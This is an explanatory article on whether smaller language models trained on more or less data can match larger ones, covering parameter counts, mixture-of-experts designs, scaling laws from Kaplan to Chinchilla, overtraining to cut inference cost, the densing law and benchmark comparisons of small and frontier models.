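# Can smaller language models trained on less data match larger ones, and what would that do to the cost of using AI?

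## What makes a language model small, and what would it mean to match a larger one?

A small language model is one with comparatively few parameters. A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some writing, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Parameters are the numbers that determine those likelihoods, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* calls them "adjustable knobs". The official page for *MiniCPM5 2B*, a model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, lists 2,516,756,480 parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions, and some have a trillion.

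A model's parameters are numbers that an automatic procedure sets in two stages. During pretraining, the procedure runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. For the leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. Post-training then trains the model further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that a program can check. This can change a model a great deal. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model built only for mathematics. On AIME 2026, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, 17% of its answers were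 right after pretraining and 94% after post-training.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a single question can take thousands of tokens.

Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications. Handling one token at inference takes about two operations for each parameter in use, by the rule of thumb in *Iris Content Guard* (2026). Training costs more per token, because the procedure must also work out how to adjust each parameter, and the usual estimate, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies, is six operations:

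training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters in use and T is the number of training tokens. Limite has 1.04 billion parameters and processed 237 billion tokens in pretraining, which gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Its developers put the total at 1.71 × 10²¹, including later training stages but not reinforcement learning.

A developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for inference every time the model is used. By the two rules above, a model, whatever its size, has used more computation for inference than for training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on. Extra spending on training can therefore be worthwhile if it lowers the cost of use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving at inference takes ten to a hundred times the training compute.

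### Total and active parameters

So far, N has meant all of a model's parameters. A dense model uses all of them for every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number used per token.

Take MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which OpenBMB released in early December 2026. It has 15 billion parameters in total and uses 2.77 billion of them for any one token, by the count in Artificial Analysis' article on the model (2026). (Artificial Analysis is an independent testing firm. The 2.5B in the name is the maker's own figure.)

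A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result and typically holds a large share of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, many parallel feed-forward parts, the experts, take the place of the single one, and a small component called the router chooses among them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the computation as

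y = Σ gᵢ(h) × Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

where h is the list of numbers that represents the current token inside the model, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the weight that the router gives it. The remaining experts do no work for that token. The next token may need quite different ones.

Memory use depends on the total parameter count. Any expert may be needed next, so the machine normally has to keep all 15 billion parameters in memory. Local Model Watch's *「MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B」15BパラメータのMoE言語モデル* (2026), on a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, lists a file of 14.9 gigabytes when each parameter takes about eight bits, and 9.9 gigabytes at about five bits. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantisation, reduces accuracy somewhat. A dense model of 2.77 billion parameters would need less than 3 gigabytes at eight bits. Computation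 depends on the active parameters. At two operations for each of its 2.77 billion active parameters, the model needs about 5.5 billion operations per token, while a dense model of 15 billion parameters would need 30 billion.

A mixture-of-experts model doesn't have to fit entirely in memory if one accepts slower output. A program can leave most experts on the device's storage and fetch them as the router selects them. Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026) gives the makers' figures of 52 tokens a second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max with no memory limit and 30 when the model has to stay within about 3 gigabytes. Reaching 30 took special training that lets the software predict which experts the next layer will need and load them early. Without much help of that kind, output can be much slower. Willison (2026) noted an iPhone running a model with 397 billion total parameters at 0.6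 tokens a second.

### Five things "small" can mean

A language model can be small in its number of parameters or in the arithmetic it does per token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that came out within days of each other in April 2026 and scored 46 and 47 on Artificial Analysis' combined index of tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B is dense, meaning it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. Qwen3.6 has a tenth of the parameters and fits in 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, but DeepSeek's model does half the arithmetic per token.

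People who call a model small may mean that it has few total parameters, few active parameters, little training data, little training compute or a low price. Active parameters cannot outnumber total parameters, and training compute is roughly six times active parameters times training tokens. Within those limits, a model can be small by one measure and large by another, as the four open models in the table show. The last column applies the compute formula to pretraining only.

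| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1.04 billion | 1.04 billion | 0.237 trillion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| Marin Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

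Here a small model means one with up to about 40 billion total parameters, few enough to run on one consumer or workstation machine. This cutoff is a convention. Quanta Magazine's article reported no consensus on a cutoff, and the largest of the small models that were new at the time had around 10 billion parameters.

Snowball falls outside that limit, although it uses fewer parameters per token than Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes Snowball and a larger model, both from the open research project Marin. The larger model trains on not quite twice as many tokens as Snowball but needs about twenty times the compute, because each token passes through more than eleven times as many parameters.

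Qwen3-30B-A3B is small by parameter count, but Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). That is some 150 times as much data as Limite got, or about 11,000 tokens per active parameter against Limite's 230. Limite is unusual, because small models have mostly been getting more data. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. By then it was twenty times the ratio that an influential 2022 study suggested was optimal. Other models wrote part of Limite's training text, and a three-billion-parameter model supplied the 5.5 million worked solutions used at the start of its post-training. Limite's total of 237 billion tokens doesn't include the data used to train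 those models.

Calling a model small because its price is low is the loosest sense of the word. The seller sets the price, which depends on the chips, the number of customers sharing them and the seller's profit margin as well as on the model. For closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, outsiders cannot tell how much of the price reflects the model itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the lack of public information about how developers build their systems as the main gap in the evidence on that subject. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure about pretraining, has to check each release separately for whether the developer has stated even the compute, duration and hardware of the final training run.

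A cheap closed model may be small, but it may also be a large model with few active parameters, a heavily quantised one, or one that its owner sells at a thin margin. Names like "mini" and "flash" don't show that a model is small. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose size is public, has 552 billion parameters in its main network.

### Three things "match" can mean

Claims that a small model matches a large one nearly always rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share that the model gets right. Since models pick tokens partly at random, testers often ask each question several times and average the results. Prignano and colleagues sampled 32 answers to every AIME problem from their pretrained model. Details of the set-up can change scores a lot. The same model got 81% on a set of grade-school word problems, but 46%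 when the testers added a marker that opens a stretch of written reasoning. The team suspects that the worked examples in the prompt did not suit that test.

Two models with the same score can be very different to use. They may fail on different questions. One may need far more memory, as with the pair from April 2026, or write far more tokens to reach its answers. Speed varies too. On the tasks in its index, Artificial Analysis measured 10.2 minutes per task for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B on the maker's own service and 29.4 minutes for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A test also measures only the tasks it includes. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the Safety Report's warning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful a model will be in the real world.

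With those cautions, "matches a larger model" can be any of three claims, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest kind of match is with a large model from an earlier year, because that target stays fixed while methods improve. Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card reach the performance of frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, within a year or less. A claim that some laptop model is "as good as GPT-4", OpenAI's best model of 2023, is of this kind. It can be true even if the laptop model is far behind what OpenAI sells today.

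It is harder to show that a small model can match today's frontier on one narrow task, but Limite comes close. It scored 94% on AIME 2026, so no model of any size can beat it by more than six points on that exam. In exchange, it gives up nearly all other abilities. Its developers write that outside mathematics it may misread a request or answer a superficially similar maths problem instead, and they intend it as a component that a more general system calls on. Even within mathematics, it may struggle with knowledge of the research literature, and its intermediate versions never got much above a quarter right on a benchmark of research-level problems.

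The strongest claim is that a small model equals today's best models on whatever people ask of it. No open-weight small model does. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and in October it put the lag at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills. If the best open-weight models are behind, the small ones are too. Nobody outside the companies can test the claim for closed models, because testing it requires knowing how big the model is.

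## Why have bigger models trained on more data usually done better?

A model with more parameters can represent finer patterns in text, and a longer training run provides more evidence about which patterns to keep. Since 2020, researchers have measured these gains by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting formulas to the results. These formulas, called scaling laws, predict how well a larger model will do before it is trained.

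They predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a passage, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 1.97. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because that would require predicting every token with certainty and people do not write that predictably.

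### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. When data was plentiful, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%. When the model was large enough, the loss was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the tokens cut it by about 6%. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

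Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go toward a larger model, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fits, the best N grew as C^0.73, which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

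Developers accordingly made models larger while training them on about the same amount of data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, and all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. That is 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and about half a token per parameter for Megatron-Turing.

### The Chinchilla correction

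Two years later a DeepMind team redid the experiment on a larger scale and got a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted, for every amount of compute, which run had the lowest loss.
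- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even if the model were perfectly trained. B / D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

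All three methods gave nearly the same result. The best model size N grew with training compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 or C^0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment made at each training step. Training works best if the learning rate shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and measured losses partway through. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they were and distorted the estimate of how model size should grow with compute. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters, and the best split of compute between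 model size and data changes somewhat as models grow. In a direct test at 10²¹ operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the optimal size under the new analysis, beat a 4.74-billion-parameter model chosen by Kaplan's rule.

The larger test was to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla got 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

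According to the formula, Chinchilla did better than Gopher because its data penalty was much smaller, which more than made up for a slightly larger size penalty. Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla also used a newer version of the training algorithm, which did better in the team's small-scale tests, and with only two comparable runs at that size, nobody can say how much this contributed to the gain.

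### The rule of thumb

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule. If D = 20N, then

C = 6ND = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

With 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute, N² = 10²², so the model has N = 100 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the model's size, four times as much compute only doubles the size.

The popular figure of 20 tokens per parameter is only approximate. The first of the three methods gives 20 to 22 over a wide range of model sizes, but the fitted formula gives 41 for a model of 10 billion parameters and 94 for one of a trillion. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, list published estimates of the exponent for model size from 0.50 to Kaplan's 0.73, with values of 0.52 to 0.58 on filtered text. They also argue that the best exponent itself changes with scale, so no fixed ratio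 can be right at every size.

### What each further gain costs

Power laws bring diminishing returns. With the exponents above, halving the size penalty takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 12 times as many tokens. Halving both takes about 91 times the compute.

Each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Chinchilla's two penalties add about 0.25 to its loss. Lowering the loss by 0.03, which raises the probability of the correct token by about 3%, would take 2.3 times Chinchilla's compute. A second reduction of 0.03 would multiply compute by another 2.6, and a third by another 3.1, bringing the total to 19 times Chinchilla's compute.

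A very small experiment shows the same pattern. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) trained a stripped-down network with 2.4 million adjustable parameters on increasingly large portions of a news archive. Training on about 30% of the data gave roughly 90% of the accuracy of training on all of it.

### Why developers train small models past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the missing part. They fixed the loss that the finished model must reach and looked for the N and D that minimise

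6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

A model's size affects the compute needed both to train it and to use it, so the more people use a model, the more compute a developer can save by making it smaller and training it on more data to compensate. For a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens with it, one calculation favours training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text, which saves 17% of the total compute. At the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

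The case is often stronger when measured in money instead of operations. Chips may reach only about 1% of their peak speed when generating output one token at a time, compared with 40 to 60% in training. Sardana and colleagues accounted for this and found that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model serving 2 trillion tokens takes only 1.3% more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

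Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is the best-known example. Meta trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than Chinchilla used. By the rule of thumb, that much compute would have been optimal for a model of about 77 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B got 1,875 tokens per parameter, 94 times what the rule recommends. *Scaling laws*, a teaching page on the subject, quotes Meta's reason, which is that such models "perform better than compute-optimal models at the same inference budget".

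The next table applies Hoffmann's formula to this case. The figures are rough because the formula's constants come from DeepMind's 2022 data and model design. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues also found, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), that rounding in the published constants biases predictions.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | Training compute (operations) | Operations per token in use |
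|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.16 trillion | 0.175 | 0.299 | 2.16 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 16 billion |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 billion |
| 60 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.088 | 0.170 | 1.95 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 120 billion |
| 77 billion | 1.55 trillion | 0.081 | 0.159 | 1.93 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 154 billion |

By this estimate, the 8-billion-parameter model matches one with 60 billion parameters. Training it takes 2.9 × 10²³ more operations, but it uses 104 billion fewer for each token it processes, so it saves computation overall after about 2.8 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in about nine months.

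That estimate is probably too favorable to the small model. Hoffmann's team had few runs above 100 tokens per parameter, so the formula was largely untested there. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, even for a 150-million-parameter model at 10,000. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated the benefit of very long training. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic, finding in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* that scaling laws stayed reliable up to 640 tokens per parameter. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since Sardana's fitted constants shifted a lot depending on which runs were included. Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,875 tokens per parameter is also higher than nearly all those that either team tested.

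More text can't make up for every difference in size, because extra tokens shrink only the data penalty. By this formula, an 8-billion-parameter model always has a size penalty of 0.175, so its loss can never fall below about 1.87. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would reach 1.80. A small model can match a moderately larger one by training on more text, but it can't match a well-trained model that is enormously larger unless something else about the data or the method improves.

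Long training has nonetheless become normal. Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1 trillion tokens, its Llama 2 successor on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Microsoft's Phi-3 medium got about 340 tokens per parameter, by the figures in the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. Even the mathematics model Limite, which was trained on little text in total, got more than eleven times the Chinchilla ratio. These cases fit the trend towards more data per parameter that Epoch AI measured. Most strong small models have been trained on far more data per parameter than the large models of 2020 to 2022, and many on more data in total, contrary to the popular idea that they needed less.

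### When fresh text runs short

A recipe that asks for 15 trillion tokens assumes that the tokens exist. If they don't, a developer can run through the same text again or have another model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured what such recycled tokens are worth. In Hoffmann's formula they replaced D with

D + η × D′

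where D′ is the number of recycled tokens and η is the value of each one relative to a fresh token, from 0 to 1. They then trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters.

Repeated text adds less value as more of it is used, and the total benefit levels off. According to the fitted constants, for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repetition can help at most as much as adding fresh text equal to about four times the original amount. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, that limit drops to about one and a half times the original amount. It falls further as fresh data per parameter rises, so repetition helps least with heavily trained models that use the most text. Paraphrasing worked better than repetition only for very small models or very small collections of text.

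### What loss says about skill

People use models to answer questions and write programs, but the loss doesn't measure how well a model does either. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

On average, models with lower loss also do better on tasks. Sardana and colleagues scored their models on a broad set of tests, and the average score rose steadily as the loss fell. Scores in single categories were noisier, partly because small models did no better than guessing on many tasks. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting performance on tasks has proved harder than predicting loss, since models that score alike when small can diverge as they grow.

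Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss is a good guide to a model's abilities only when the training data stays the same. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But a model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels can have equal losses and be good at different things. Earlier work by Lourie's group found that as few as 39% of tasks improve with scale in a regular way.

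Developers rarely train small and large models on the same text, so a formula for pretraining loss fitted to one company's models cannot show that another company's small model has caught up. Finding out requires testing the models, and post-training and longer reasoning can change test scores a great deal without changing the pretraining loss.

### Do small experiments predict large models?

The disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results shows the risk of drawing conclusions from small models. Lourie and colleagues recount how later studies traced much of it to technical choices that affect small models most, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the settings at each size. Besiroglu and colleagues, who partly reconstructed DeepMind's Chinchilla data, found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Chinchilla's main conclusion has held up better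 than its exact figures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold even with sizeable errors in the fitted numbers.

Forecasts of loss have since become very accurate when the training recipe stays fixed. Marin, the project behind Snowball, fitted a scaling law to small runs and registered its forecast before training a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the full run. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average forecast error of 0.15% for models of up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on text mixtures not used to fit its law.

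How small the models in scaling experiments can be depends largely on how thoroughly their training settings are tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The search is still practical because, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training one billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

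Their fits held across about one order of magnitude in size. Much further out, separate samples of runs from the same experiment gave very different values for the floor E, which makes up most of the forecast at large scale. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), which used 485 published models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws, also found that predictions are generally most accurate when they come from models close in size to the one being predicted. Marin's 300-fold jump in compute shows that longer extrapolations can work when the training recipe is carefully standardised. Many recent small models have improved through changes to their training data, and for such changes Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments still have limited power to predict results at large scale.

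## How close do small models come to large ones on tests?

Tests can show whether one company's small model has caught up with another's large one, but it is hard to convert a difference in scores into a difference in size. If one model gets 60% on an exam and another gets 65%, the five points might correspond to twice as many parameters or twenty times as many.

A group from Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a company that helped found the lab behind the MiniCPM models, proposed a way to convert one into the other. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, trained a family of reference models and estimated what score a reference model of any size would get. For any other model they could then find the reference model with the same score and compare the two sizes. They called the ratio capability density:

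ρ = N̂(S) / N

Here N is the model's actual number of parameters, S is its score, and N̂(S) is its "effective" size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get that score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

### From size to loss to score

Xiao and colleagues trained reference models at six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. Most were too small to do better than random guessing on the tests, but their loss still fell smoothly as size increased. The group therefore found the effective size in two steps, first relating size to loss and then loss to score.

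They also measured the loss only on answers, because a test score depends only on the answer, while the usual loss averages over every token of a text. They gave each model a test question and measured the probability it assigned to a correct worked answer. Most tests come without worked answers, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write them. For multiple-choice tests, the answer was an analysis of the question followed by the letter of the right option, since the loss on a single letter is too erratic to use.

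The first fit has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, without the floor E:

L = a / N^α + b / D^β

The second fit needs models that can actually pass some of the tests. For this the group used finished and half-trained models from its own MiniCPM-3 series, with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters, and drew an S-shaped curve through their losses and scores:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

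The small letters other than e are fitted constants. The curve is flat near the score for guessing when the loss is high, and flat again near the best possible score when the loss is very low. To test the curve, the group fitted it only to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions. The predictions were close.

Running both formulas backwards converts a score into a loss, and the loss into a size. Because many combinations of parameters and training tokens give the same loss, the group fixed the reference model's training data at one trillion tokens. A model's effective size is therefore the number of parameters a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would need to get the same score.

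### A doubling every three months or so

Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open models, beginning with Meta's first Llama in February 2023. The set included later Llamas, Microsoft's Phi models, Mistral's models and the group's own MiniCPM series. They used five tests: MMLU for academic knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard for logic puzzles, MATH for competition problems, and HumanEval and MBPP for short programming tasks. They took the scores from each developer's technical report where they could.

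The first Llama had a density below 0.1. By 2024 Google's Gemma 2 9B and the group's MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The group then fitted a line to the highest density achieved by each date:

ln ρ_max = A × t + B

With t in days, A came to 0.0073, so the best density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. The paper also gives the doubling time as 3.3 months, slightly longer, probably because rounding A down to 0.007 gives 99 days. Xiao and colleagues called the trend the densing law. It means that about three months after a model comes out, somebody releases one with half the parameters and the same scores.

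Their main example is from their own laboratory. MiniCPM-1, released on 1 February 2024 with 2.4 billion parameters, roughly equalled Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, released four months earlier on 27 September 2023. It had 35% as many parameters, close to the fitted line's prediction of about 40% for that interval.

A later version of the study, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The trend therefore continued beyond the first set of models, but slightly more slowly.

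The 2024 paper also reports that the pace picked up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On MMLU alone, the slope rose from 0.0048 to 0.0073, cutting the doubling time from about 144 days to 95. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to more investment and a growing supply of good open models that smaller research groups could build on.

### What the density figure includes

A model's density rises when its developer trains it for longer, because the reference model always gets a trillion tokens but the models compared with it may get many more. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mostly to larger and cleaner training data, citing the roughly tenfold growth in Llama's training text between its first and third versions.

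By the Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as an 80-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. Extra training data alone would therefore raise the smaller model's density from 1 to about 10. The real effect is probably smaller, because the formula overstates the benefit of very long training runs. Still, much of the gain in density may come from extra data, so the densing law is evidence only that models need fewer parameters for a given score.

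Density also becomes unstable as scores rise. A reference model trained on a trillion tokens can't get its loss below b / D^β, however large it is. As a model's loss approaches that limit, each halving of the remaining distance multiplies its effective size by 7.7, if Chinchilla's exponent applies. Near the flat top of the S-curve, one or two points of score also correspond to a large change in loss. Together, these effects can make a small improvement on a nearly solved test look like a huge gain in density. Xiao and colleagues expect models to do well on the existing tests soon, and call for new ones.

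Density measurements also depend on the choice of reference models. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs on the same text as MiniCPM-3-4B, which scored near the top of the density chart, at about three times the reference level, so most of that gain presumably came from longer training or other differences in how it was made. Reference models trained on different text would give different densities, and perhaps a different doubling time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the reference models and the tests. On tests of obscure facts, newer open models of a given size have hardly improved.

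A line through the highest density at each date follows the record-holders, and the typical model falls below it. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of 2024, was well below the record density. The line can also be distorted if a developer includes test questions in the training data, whether by cheating or through carelessness, because this would inflate the model's density and make it more likely to set the record. Xiao and colleagues say this problem remains unsolved because many developers mix question-and-answer data into pretraining.

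For the same reason, they tested only base models, which come straight out of pretraining, and left out post-trained ones. That makes the comparison cleaner, but few people use base models. The law also doesn't cover small models that reason at length before they answer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a future version should divide by the amount of arithmetic a model does to answer, not by its size. Density is also ambiguous for mixtures of experts. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B has 5.4 times as many total parameters as active ones, so its density depends on which count goes into the formula. If density doubles every 3.5 months, the difference between the two results equals eight or nine months of progress.

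### Small models against the frontier of a year earlier

Somala and Emberson's 2025 study for Epoch AI compares small models directly with the strongest models in the world, whereas density compares models with an artificial yardstick. They took the best open models that fit on a single top-end gaming card and measured how much earlier the strongest models had reached the same scores. The card at the time was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and limits a model to about 40 billion parameters. The small models lagged by about seven months on two exam-style tests, six on Artificial Analysis' index, and twelve on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

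The table gives some of the scores behind that comparison. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions with ten options each. The last column is Artificial Analysis' index as it stood in 2025.

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Index (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | undisclosed | 75% | 84% | 52 |
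| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% | 41 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% | 74% | 42 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% | 82% | 51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, July version | July 2025 | 30.5 billion | 71% | 81% | 53 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | undisclosed | 85% | 87% | 69 |

EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, and Alibaba's Qwen3 came close to o1 on all three measures about seven months after o1's release. They were far behind GPT-5, which OpenAI released days later, though the gap depended heavily on the test. EXAONE was 5 points behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, where both already scored well, but 18 points behind on the index.

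The densing law leaves out post-trained models, but the two DeepSeek models can be used to check whether it holds for them. DeepSeek trained both, starting from Qwen models, on the output of its much larger R1. The second came out four months after the first and got about the same scores with a quarter of the parameters. The law would have predicted a drop to about 40%, so this pair shrank faster. It is only one pair, picked because it fits well, and the second model learned from an improved teacher. A speaker at AI Engineer, a series of talks for developers, said that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen beats Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 a year and a half later. That is an impression from daily use, but the timing roughly fits the law, under which a fifteenfold reduction should take about fourteen months.

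Similar scores can mean very little when both models do only slightly better than guessing. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 31% on GPQA Diamond, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, released ten months later, got 30%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would be 225 times as many as Llama has. On LMArena, GPT-4 was ahead, at 1,275 to 1,225.

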